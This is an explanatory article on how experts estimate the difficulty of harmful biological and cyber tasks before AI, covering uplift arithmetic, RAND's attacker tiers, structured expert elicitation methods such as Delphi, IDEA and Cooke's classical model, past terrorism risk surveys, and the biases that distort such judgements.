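# Expert estimates of how hard harmful tasks were before AI

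## What a pre-AI skill barrier is and why it must be estimated

A pre-AI skill barrier is the skill, time and money that a given kind of person needed to complete a harmful task without help from an AI system. Most research on these barriers concerns the misuse of biology and attacks on computer systems. It grew once companies began to sell language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, that could explain laboratory work and write software. To find out whether its model makes an attack easier, a company has to compare how people do with and without it. The success rate, time or cost without AI is the baseline, and the change from that baseline when people have access to AI is the uplift.

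Researchers cannot directly measure the baseline for the tasks that matter most. They cannot, for example, recruit volunteers for a biological attack and count how many succeed. So they ask practitioners, such as virologists or penetration testers (security specialists whom organisations pay to break into their own systems), for numerical estimates. How useful those estimates are depends first on whether everyone was estimating the same thing.

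### A probability with conditions attached

"How hard was it?" sounds like a question with one answer. It has no answer until someone fixes the conditions, which one can write as a conditional probability:

P(success | person, task, time, money, tools)

A pre-AI skill barrier is the chance that a person of a stated kind completes a stated task, given stated effort, money and tools. Experts can express it as a success rate for a fixed person and fixed resources, or as the skill, time or money needed to reach a fixed success rate, such as 50%. So one expert who answers "about 5%" and another who answers "two years" may agree completely.

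Experts make their own assumptions about any condition a question leaves open, so a careful survey has to specify many details. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on preventing theft of AI models' learned parameters, RAND asked experts how feasible 38 attack methods were for attackers of different strength. It told them to assume an average technology company with only commonplace security, consider a single operation, count a partial step as success if it directly advanced the theft, and judge feasibility at the time of asking. These details change the answer a great deal. For example, a method with a 2% chance of success in one attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

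Skill, time and cost are separate conditions, but each can partly substitute for the others. Money buys equipment, ready-made tools and other people's labour. Time allows practice, so someone who can fail twenty times may learn what a trained person knew at the start. Skill reduces the need for both money and time. An estimate of the skill required is therefore of little use unless it also states a budget and a deadline. Cost also depends on who is paying and what they already own. RAND points out that a government hacking agency that has already built its tools pays far less for its next operation than a newcomer would pay to start from nothing.

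The main limit on this exchange is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice or from a mentor and that written instructions do not fully convey. Someone who lacks it may be able to hire a person who has it, or acquire it through long practice. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws on the sociologist Harry Collins, who divided tacit knowledge into a weak form (things people could write down but have not), a bodily form, and a communal form that comes from belonging to a group of specialists. Zhang also cites work by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that identifies tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. Two experts can therefore both be right when one says that all the information for a task was public and the other says that hardly anyone could have done it.

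### Sorting people into tiers

Much of this literature concerns novices, people with little or no hands-on experience of the task, but definitions vary. OpenAI counts anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse for Amazon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Their biology participants had completed at least one college-level course in a field such as microbiology or genetics but had not finished a life sciences degree. Anthropic's policy, as Zhang quotes it, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a "basic" background. A biology graduate would therefore fall into Anthropic's lowest category but have too much training for Amazon's study.

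To classify attackers on computer systems, many researchers use RAND's operational-capacity scale, which runs from OC1 to OC5. Each level describes an operation by its people, time, budget and starting position. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, reprints the definitions.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure |
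| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

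The ladder is convenient because attackers' resources all rise together from one level to the next, but RAND acknowledges that this also makes it crude. OC3, for example, includes both criminal groups and insiders, who may have far less money and expertise but already have access to what they want to steal. RAND grouped the two because defending against them costs about the same. That makes sense for planning defenses, but it is a poor reason to group them when estimating difficulty.

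Zhang's taxonomy, part of a master's project at Tsinghua University dated June 2026, splits the ladder into six attributes: technical sophistication in handling AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Infrastructure has four tiers and each of the others has five, which makes 12,500 possible profiles. AI sophistication doesn't apply to a pre-AI barrier, which leaves 2,500. One of Zhang's examples is a microbiologist with graduate training who works alone, uses a shared university laboratory, can spend less than $1,000 and has one to six months. No rung of the OC ladder fits this person, who is strong in knowledge and patience but weak in everything money buys.

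The tier boundaries rest on uneven evidence. Zhang based the money tiers on the known costs of past plots and attacks, and warns that data for the top tier are sparse. Zhang based the time tiers on a database of 1,360 terrorism cases, only 272 of which had usable dates, and on figures for how long intruders stay inside a computer network before they are noticed. The terrorism dates cover preparation and the network figures cover the attack itself, so Zhang treats both as rough guides. The tiers are good enough to ensure that two experts picture the same sort of person, but they don't measure how many such people exist.

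### What "before AI" means

The formula must specify which tools count as "pre-AI". The strictest definition excludes computers and allows only books, colleagues and laboratory work, which suits comparisons with older historical cases. A more common definition allows the internet but not language models. Gupta and colleagues used this one, defining uplift relative to public tools, and their participants without a model had a traditional search engine. A third option is to name a year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company considers a model too dangerous to release without safeguards, measures biological and chemical assistance against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

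Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a different comparison. When deciding whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, Google considers, among other things, what other publicly available models can already do. If they are as capable and have few safeguards, the release probably adds little risk. This comparison is reasonable for judging a single release, but it would be a misleading measure of how far AI has lowered the barrier, because the reference point changes with every new model. Zhang describes evaluations that lack a shared reference point as each "measuring a delta against a different zero". If five models in a row each raised a novice's chance of success by a fifth over the model before, each increase would look modest, but together they would multiply the original chance by about two and a half.

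A baseline from a fixed year avoids the drift but is hard to recreate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists contamination among the threats to a trial, meaning that people who are supposed to work without AI use it anyway, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups. Ordinary web searches now often return AI-written answers, so even participants who follow the rules may get some help. Organisers also cannot remove what people have already learned from AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects most laboratory studies to recruit college students who are already familiar with AI systems, and a student who has spent two years learning biology with a chatbot keeps that knowledge when the chatbot is taken away.

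Contamination raises the measured baseline, but other effects can raise or lower it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also describes participants who lose heart on learning that they will not get the AI, which makes AI look more useful than it is. Others try harder to compete with those who got it, which makes AI look less useful than it is.

Even a perfectly clean trial would usually rely on a proxy task, a harmless task chosen because it needs skills similar to those of the harmful one. Somebody then has to judge how far success at the proxy carries over to the harmful task. Evidence of the 2021 baseline comes mainly from records, older data and the memories of people who did the work at the time, which is the practical reason for asking them.

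### The arithmetic of uplift

Suppose that 12% of novices complete some task with an AI system's help. To work out how much the AI contributed, we also need the baseline, which is the percentage who would have completed the task without it.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12% | 4 (a fourfold uplift) | 9 percentage points |
| 9% | 12% | 1.33 (a third more) | 3 percentage points |
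| 12% | 12% | 1 (no uplift) | 0 percentage points |

If an expert panel estimates the baseline success rate at 3% when it is really 9%, a 12% success rate with AI would look like a fourfold increase rather than an increase of a third. Overstating the old barrier understates the baseline and so overstates what AI has added.

The ratio and the difference can also rank actors differently. If AI takes a novice from 0.1% to 0.4%, the ratio is again four, but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points. If it takes a well-equipped team from 60% to 75%, the ratio is only 1.25, but the difference is 15 percentage points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and groups with similar resources may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high baseline, but that a modest improvement may matter more for them because they can combine it with specialist staff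 and advanced facilities. A single uplift figure for "users" hides this, and the paper recommends separate figures for each group and level of expertise.

Ratios are also unstable when the baseline is low. In a group of 100 people working without AI, a 3% success rate means three people. If the success rate with AI is 12%, the ratio is 4, but it would be 12 if only one person had succeeded without AI and 2.4 if five had. If nobody had, the ratio would be undefined. A trial of affordable size therefore gives the least information about the baseline on the hardest tasks, which worry people most. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish the scores of people alone, of the AI alone and of the two together, along with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. Readers can then at least see how much the ratio depends on a handful of successes.

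The trial's deadline also matters. Suppose a task takes a novice 40 hours without AI and 20 hours with it. A trial that stops after 30 hours would find that everyone with AI succeeds and everyone without it fails. A trial that stops after 60 hours would find that AI halves the time but doesn't raise the success rate. Both results would be correct, and whether either matters depends on how long the real adversary is willing to wait.

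### Who needs the baseline, and where estimates come from

AI companies need to estimate the pre-AI skill barrier because many of their safety rules depend on a comparison with it. Besides the 2021 reference point, OpenAI applies a "net new" test when it chooses which dangers to track, meaning that the actor could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost with existing tools. Zhang read the published policies of twelve developers as of April 2026 and found that those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either CBRN or cyber misuse. The policy of the start-up Magic was unusually specific. It described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, who has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Even there, the task is only roughly specified and the probability is vague.

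Risk modellers need a number for every part of a risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break a risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. They first estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from historical rates, case studies and expert review, and then estimate how AI would change it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), from the same organisation, SaferAI, argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a model's capability score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace one. Regulators have begun to ask for such estimates too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to model systemic risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*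 publicly summarises how the company assesses them.

The most direct way to get a baseline is structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting numerical estimates and their uncertainty from several experts and combining them. In the Delphi method and its variant IDEA, experts revise their first answers after seeing or discussing the other experts' answers.

Psychological experiments test whether people who know a task well can judge how hard it is for beginners. The tasks are harmless, so experimenters can check each judgement against how beginners perform.

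Timed tasks allow a similar check on working professionals. Someone estimates how long a job will take, and a clock supplies the answer.

Past attempts at harmful tasks show what people achieved with actual budgets and deadlines. The record is small and skewed because many of the most capable operations never become public.

In a red-team exercise, people play the adversary under supervision so that others can judge how far they would get. If the exercise ends in a written plan, the result still depends on the judges' opinion of whether the plan would work.

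Controlled uplift trials randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Researchers have run them in biology laboratories and in cybersecurity. The control group, which works without AI, provides a measured baseline, though usually for a proxy task.

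## How structured expert elicitation works and its record in other fields

Structured expert elicitation is a way to collect estimates from specialists while limiting the influence of who answers, how each of them reads the question and whether they have already heard the most senior person's opinion. All three would affect a baseline made by emailing a few specialists and averaging their replies. The method grew out of large engineering studies in the 1970s, and panels have since used it to estimate sea-level rise, volcanic hazards and the burden of food-borne disease.

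Suppose an evening college wants to know what percentage of complete beginners could juggle three balls for a minute after five hours of practice from a book, and nobody has tested this. A question about how much skill a harmful task required before AI has the same form.

### From recruiting a panel to a final estimate

Organisers start by recruiting people who know different parts of the problem. To estimate how hard juggling is, they might recruit a circus performer, who knows what the skill takes, and a teacher, who has watched hundreds of beginners try it. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes diverse groups as best practice because members bring different perspectives and can question each other's reasoning. Credentials alone are a weak guide to whose estimates to trust. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson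 and Cooke looked at 33 professional studies and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, meaning that the true answers fell inside their ranges about as often as they had said they would.

The organisers then word the question, which has to specify the beginners' ages, whether the five hours fall on one day and how many attempts each person gets. They also have to make sure the experts understand the form of the answer. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run clinical trials, recommends explaining any statistical terms and working through a practice question first.

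Each expert then answers alone. In the primer's procedure, an analyst plots everyone's answers without names, so that nobody defers to a senior colleague, and the group discusses the plots. Much of the disagreement at this stage may come from experts interpreting the question differently. For example, the performer may have been picturing adults and the teacher ten-year-olds. After the discussion, the experts answer again, and the organisers combine the second set of answers.

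### Delphi, IDEA and the Sheffield framework

The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, collects expert estimates without a meeting. Experts fill in a questionnaire, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers and revise their own, over two or more rounds. Anonymity protects junior members from pressure. But an expert who sees only that everyone else said 40% may move towards 40% without learning why the others chose it.

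The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a real conversation between two private rounds. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used it to rank emerging issues in biotechnology, explains that the discussion is for sharing information and agreeing on what terms mean. Nobody has to reach a consensus. For numerical questions, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* used a four-step format:

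1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first discourages people from fixing on a best guess and then adding a little on either side. Because each expert picks a confidence level, the analyst has to convert the ranges to the same level, usually by stretching or shrinking them in proportion. Suppose the juggling teacher gives a low of 10%, a high of 50% and a best guess of 20%, with 60% confidence. The analyst can convert this to a 90% range by multiplying each distance from the best guess by 90/60, which gives 5% to 65%. This is a rough rule, and it assumes that the teacher's 60% ranges contain the true value 60% of the time.

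The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, also begins with private judgements, but the experts then agree on a single probability distribution. A facilitator shows them their individual distributions, leads a discussion and asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing it. The agreed distribution need not match any expert's own opinion. The result has reasons behind it, but the method relies on the facilitator to stop a forceful expert from steering the group.

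### Ways of combining the answers

Organisers who don't want the experts to negotiate have to combine their answers mathematically. The simplest way is to give each answer equal weight. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that choosing weights adds uncertainty, which equal weights avoid.

Even when every expert gets equal weight, analysts can average the estimates in several ways. Suppose three experts put a novice's chance of success at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 3.7%, while the median and the geometric mean are both 1%. Estimates of rare events often spread over several orders of magnitude, so two analysts with the same answers could report baselines that differ almost fourfold.

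Quantile averaging, an easy and popular way to combine experts' ranges, averages the lower ends and the upper ends separately. This can produce a narrow range that every expert considers impossible. If one expert is sure that the answer lies between 0 and 10 and another is sure that it lies between 90 and 100, the combined range is 45 to 55. Averaging their probabilities instead keeps both possibilities open, each with half the weight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that in 18 of the same 33 studies, a standard test at the 5% level would have rejected the ranges produced by quantile averaging as statistically inaccurate.

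### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed weighting experts by how well they answer "seed questions", whose answers the organisers can check. For example, the college might know how many beginners in ten earlier classes could juggle after various amounts of practice. It would ask the panel to estimate those results along with the real target.

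For every question each expert gives three values, known as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, an even chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. The three values divide the scale into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring, which starts by comparing those shares with what happened:

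T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of seed questions, pₖ is the share of true answers that should fall in bin k, and sₖ is the share that did. An empty bin adds zero to T. T grows as the two sets of shares diverge. The calibration score C is the probability of a T at least this large if the expert's stated probabilities were right. The analyst reads C from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. C runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

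An expert could score well on calibration with hopelessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score:

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

In this formula, rₖ is the fraction of the plausible scale that bin k covers. The scale runs from the lowest to the highest value among the experts' answers and the truth, with 10% added at each end. The value of I is larger when an expert puts most of the probability into a small part of the scale. The analyst averages I over the seed questions and weights each expert in proportion to C × I. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined panel scores best on the seed questions.

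In this example, the college's experts are a teacher, a performer and a shopkeeper who sells juggling balls, and the numbers are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert spaces the three values the same way on all ten seed questions, and the scale is always 0 to 100%.

| | Teacher | Performer | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answer on the seeds (5%, 50%, 95%) | 20, 40, 60 | 45, 50, 55 | 10, 50, 90 |
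| True answers in each bin, out of ten | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
| Calibration, C | 0.68 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| Information, I | 0.56 | 1.76 | 0.04 |
| Weight | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Answer on the target (5%, 50%, 95%) | 5, 15, 35 | 45, 50, 55 | 10, 50, 90 |

For the teacher, T = 20 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)], which is about 1.5, and the chance of a larger value is 0.68. The teacher's information score is 0.05 ln(0.05/0.2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.2) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.4), or 0.56. The performer is three times as informative as the teacher, but six of the ten true answers fell outside the performer's 90% ranges, so the performer's calibration score is almost 400 times lower. The shopkeeper is well calibrated, but the shopkeeper's estimates give almost no information.

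The panel's combined distribution for the target has a median of about 45% with equal weights and about 16% with performance weights. Depending on the weights, the college would conclude from the same three people's answers either that nearly half of beginners can learn to juggle in five hours or that about one in six can.

The weights in this example are lopsided, as real ones are too. Colson and Cooke report that in the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. In 12 of the studies, the best-scoring combination was identical to the best single expert, so a panel's combined estimate can be just one person's opinion.

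### Whether performance weights work

One early experiment at a technical training institution tested whether the scores track expertise. Teachers did significantly better than students on technical questions, in both calibration and information, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). The same paper is more critical of the early comparisons between performance weights and equal weights. Cooke and Louis Goossens judged the two methods by the product of calibration and information, which also sets the performance weights, and they computed it on the same seed questions they had used for weighting.

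The obvious remedy is to set the weights on some seed questions and test them on others. Robert Clemen did this by removing one seed question at a time. In a preliminary look at 14 studies, performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but later found no significant difference across 40.

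Cooke objects that removing one seed question at a time biases the test against performance weights. For example, one expert might give a coin an 80% chance of heads and another might give it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the reweighted forecast gives tails only a 32% chance. The tester then scores that forecast on the removed tail. The objection seems right for a case like this, but it doesn't show how much of the disappointing result in real studies comes from the same effect.

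Colson and Cooke therefore held back a fifth of the seed questions at a time for testing, in every possible combination. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be about 0.001. Performance weights typically had a combined score 1.44 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.36 times when they were tested on the same seeds used to set them. In the worst study, performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights.

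Cooke invented the method, and his own score is still used to judge it. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted panels' advantage came from being about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones. They were less well calibrated, with about three-quarters of the equally weighted panels' accuracy score. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, since the accuracy scores of individual experts differ by orders of magnitude. Still, someone mainly worried that the truth lies outside the stated range has a reason to prefer equal weights. An earlier exhaustive test by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues favored performance weighting on a measure that doesn't depend on Cooke's score. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million comparisons.

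Calleo has found a different weakness. The formula for C treats the seed questions as independent, but organisers often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. If all ten of the college's seeds came from one unusually athletic school, even a calibrated expert would guess too low on most of them and would look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Each additional seed of the same kind helps less, and if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them provides more information than about 15 independent questions.

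*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* notes that the IDEA protocol did well against prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, written by people who developed IDEA, credits it with accurate predictions of which research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Replication is a good test because the predictions can eventually be checked. These results favour private estimates and structured discussion for questions that can be checked in this way, but they don't show how well IDEA panels do on questions that are never settled.

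### Seed questions close to the target

Most of this record comes from fields with plenty of measurements. According to Calleo, organisers usually draw their seed questions from the same measurement campaign as the target question. An expert who gives good ranges for last year's readings at a volcano has shown a skill very similar to the one needed to estimate next year's. Forecasting tournaments rely on the same advantage. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project could identify its superforecasters because it could keep checking forecasts against current events.

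Research on misuse mostly lacks seed questions about tasks similar to the target. For example, organisers might ask what share of novices could complete a harmful task in six months without AI, but no one has a set of earlier results for similar tasks. Organisers can always write seed questions about the surrounding subject. One of the 33 studies, labelled "Biol_Agent", had 12 experts and 12 seed questions, and weighting the experts by performance scored about twice as well on the held-back questions as weighting them equally. Of the studies that Calleo reanalysed, one dealt with political violence and another with terrorism and conflict.

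How closely a seed question matches the question being estimated matters more than whether they share a general topic. A virologist may know infection rates very well and still misjudge what a beginner can do in a laboratory, especially since experts find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know (the curse of knowledge). If the seeds test only knowledge of virology, Cooke's formula could give most of the weight to the expert who is worst at judging beginners. Suitable seeds would be beginners' measured success rates at comparable harmless tasks. Without them, equal weights are probably safer, because the organisers have no evidence for preferring one expert to another.

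### The Lugar survey

Terrorism is the nearest field with a long history of experts estimating probabilities. Its most cited figures come from *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). Lugar, a US senator, and his staff approached 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 gave the estimates he published.

| Attack | Within 5 years: median | Mean | Within 10 years: median | Mean |
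|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorism | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorism | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") terrorism | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

None of these attacks had happened when Booker, Baxter and Scouras reviewed the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). They call the experts' predictive ability poor. The blog Arms Control Wonk had already remarked in 2009 that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to prove accurate.

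The absence of an attack during the decade is only weak evidence that the experts' estimates were too high. If the four kinds of attack are independent, the ten-year medians imply a 67% chance of at least one attack and a 33% chance of none. The same calculation for five years gives a 48% chance of at least one attack. Lugar's report put the combined risks at "as high as" 50% over five years and "as much as" 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce those figures from the averages or medians, but Lugar may have got them by combining the medians in this way.

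The answers themselves are better grounds for doubt. Estimates of the probability of a nuclear explosion within five years ranged from 0% to 100%. The median for chemical terrorism was 15% over both five and ten years, which would mean that the second five years added no risk. Booker and colleagues also found that 12% of all replies fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each neighbouring band. They suspect that many people simply wrote 50%, and people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea.

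Lugar's survey used hardly any of the procedure described above. His respondents gave single numbers without ranges or reasons, in one round, and nobody scored them on seed questions. They had to decide for themselves how many deaths counted as "numerous fatalities". Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues traced 119 documents that cite it, most of which take the results at face value.

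### The dispute over the US bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment divided a biological attack into 17 successive stages and assigned probabilities to the possible outcomes of each stage for 28 biological agents. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of its 2008 review, reports that the department asked specialists to judge thousands of conditional outcomes. For each outcome, they had to supply a probability distribution over its probability. The reviewers showed that single probabilities would have given the same results.

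The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, objected on more basic grounds to the department's use of experts' guesses about how likely an adversary was to pick a given course. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist can respond to protection by choosing another target, so the council said these probabilities should be outputs of a model of the adversary's aims and options, not inputs to the assessment. The department had also published only relative risks, so nobody could recover the absolute probabilities and check them. The council advised against using the assessment for any decision until the department had corrected these and other faults.

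The Department of Homeland Security disputed the review while it was still a draft. Its *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) argues that the intelligence analysts had already taken terrorists' aims into account when they gave their probabilities. It also objects that the council's alternative models assume an adversary who knows which choices will do the most damage, when the government's own models cannot always predict that. The second objection is strong, because an expert who has studied real groups may know that they often choose badly, and a model of a perfect planner would miss this.

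The Department of Homeland Security also commissioned Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt to poll seven leading risk analysts. According to their letter in the department's *Attachments to the DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), five agreed that probabilistic methods were useful for analyzing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to add other methods without discarding these. The seven may not have known the 2006 assessment, so the poll supports the general approach but is weak evidence about how the department had applied it. After the final report came out, the department promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations.

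The council's main objection applies less to estimates of a pre-AI skill barrier than to estimates of the probability of an attack. A barrier estimate concerns whether a person who tries would succeed, so it doesn't require predicting whether anyone will try. Some of the difficulty remains, because a sensible attacker looks for the easiest route and an expert may have a harder one in mind. The complaint about asking for thousands of numbers applies in full. Ezell and von Winterfeldt add that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones. A panel might therefore agree that trained biologists are ten times as likely to succeed as novices but have little idea whether the probabilities are 1% and 0.1% or 50% and 5%, and uplift calculations need those absolute figures.

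Defenders of elicitation reply that there is little other evidence about rare events. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes this argument by quoting the risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, who call expert judgement "the main source for reducing epistemic uncertainty" about terrorism. It also cites a warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that checking forecasts of rare events against the past yields little information. If one panel puts the risk of an attack at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, the probability of 20 years without an attack is 82% under the first estimate and 98% under the second. Twenty years without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

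## Experiments on how experts misjudge difficulty

Panels on misuse rarely have seed questions close to what they are estimating, so nobody can tell from their record whether they tend to guess too high or too low. Psychologists have studied similar judgements on harmless tasks, where they can compare estimates with what people did. Several of the errors they found make a task look easier for a beginner than it is, which understates what AI adds, while others make the task look harder and so overstate it.

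### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable once you know it. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome was from the account alone. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended, but each group was given a different ending, so three of the four were false. In one version, students who hadn't read an ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%.

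Fischhoff found the same effect for all 24 outcomes he tested, across four events. When people believed an outcome had happened, the probability they gave it was 10.8 percentage points higher on average, which roughly doubled the odds. The odds rose more for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand.

Fischhoff then gave 80 other students the endings and asked them to answer as they would have without that knowledge. The shift was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students had to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the ending, and the shift was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original. The third experiment most resembles the work of a panel on pre-AI barriers, because the experts have to set aside what they know to judge how hard a task was for people who didn't know it.

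Later work confirms the bias but suggests that it is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a similar average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The bias was smaller for real events than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so the smaller effects are probably the better guide to barrier estimates.

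Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, also lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025. These are a reason not to rely on the exact size of the 1975 effect, though they don't outweigh the pooled results.

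Expertise doesn't reliably protect against hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight Bias* that a 1991 analysis found less of it among experts, but a 2004 analysis with a tighter definition of expertise found no relation between expertise and the bias. They also report that the bias grows when people have a good causal story about what happened. A panel that has just read a vivid case study of a successful attack may therefore judge the attack to have been easier than it was. A case study of a failure could have the opposite effect.

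Knowing that AI can now do a task may similarly make experts think the task was always easy. If this knowledge doubled the odds of success that an expert gave a novice without AI, a 5% baseline would become 9.5%. If the success rate with AI were 12%, the uplift ratio would fall from 2.4 to about 1.3. This is an extrapolation, because Fischhoff's students learned how an event had ended, while the expert learns that AI, rather than a novice, can do the task. Some experts might even conclude instead that the task was hard enough to need AI.

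### The curse of knowledge

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, used company earnings to measure how hard it is to set aside what one knows. They gave 51 business students reports on eight companies and asked them to predict each company's earnings for 1980. Other students saw the same reports along with the actual earnings, and had to estimate the first group's average prediction. The model for their estimates was:

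estimate = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × first group's average prediction

A w of 0 means people ignore what they know, as they should, and a w of 1 means they assume that everyone else knows it too. For example, if the first group predicted earnings of $3 a share and the company earned $4, someone with a w of 0.5 would guess that the group had predicted $3.50.

Students who knew the earnings showed some bias even though they earned a dollar for each answer within 10% of the right one. Showing them the right answer after each guess made no difference. The bias fell by about half when students traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction. The less biased students traded slightly more, and they seem to have known they were less biased. Most expert panels have nothing comparable, although discussion could have a similar effect if the people who best understand beginners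 also spoke up more.

In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (2006), Loewenstein, Moore and Weber studied a task closer to a skill barrier. They showed 66 students short clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures and asked what share of their classmates would spot the difference. Without help, 20% of students spotted it. Students guessed 30% when they had no hint and 58% when the experimenters had told them the difference.

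Among the students without a hint, 13 found the difference themselves. They guessed that 63% of the others would find it too, which was three times too high, while those who had failed guessed 22%. Practitioners most resemble the 13 who succeeded, because they too have learned to do the task and are then asked how many others could.

Loewenstein and colleagues warn against applying this result to every kind of task. The problems in their experiment required an insight that seems obvious once one has it. Knowing the answer to a trivia question, by contrast, often helps people predict how others will do, because when the answer surprises them, they realize that few people will know it. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the parts of a harmful task that depend on noticing something than to those that depend on practised manual skill.

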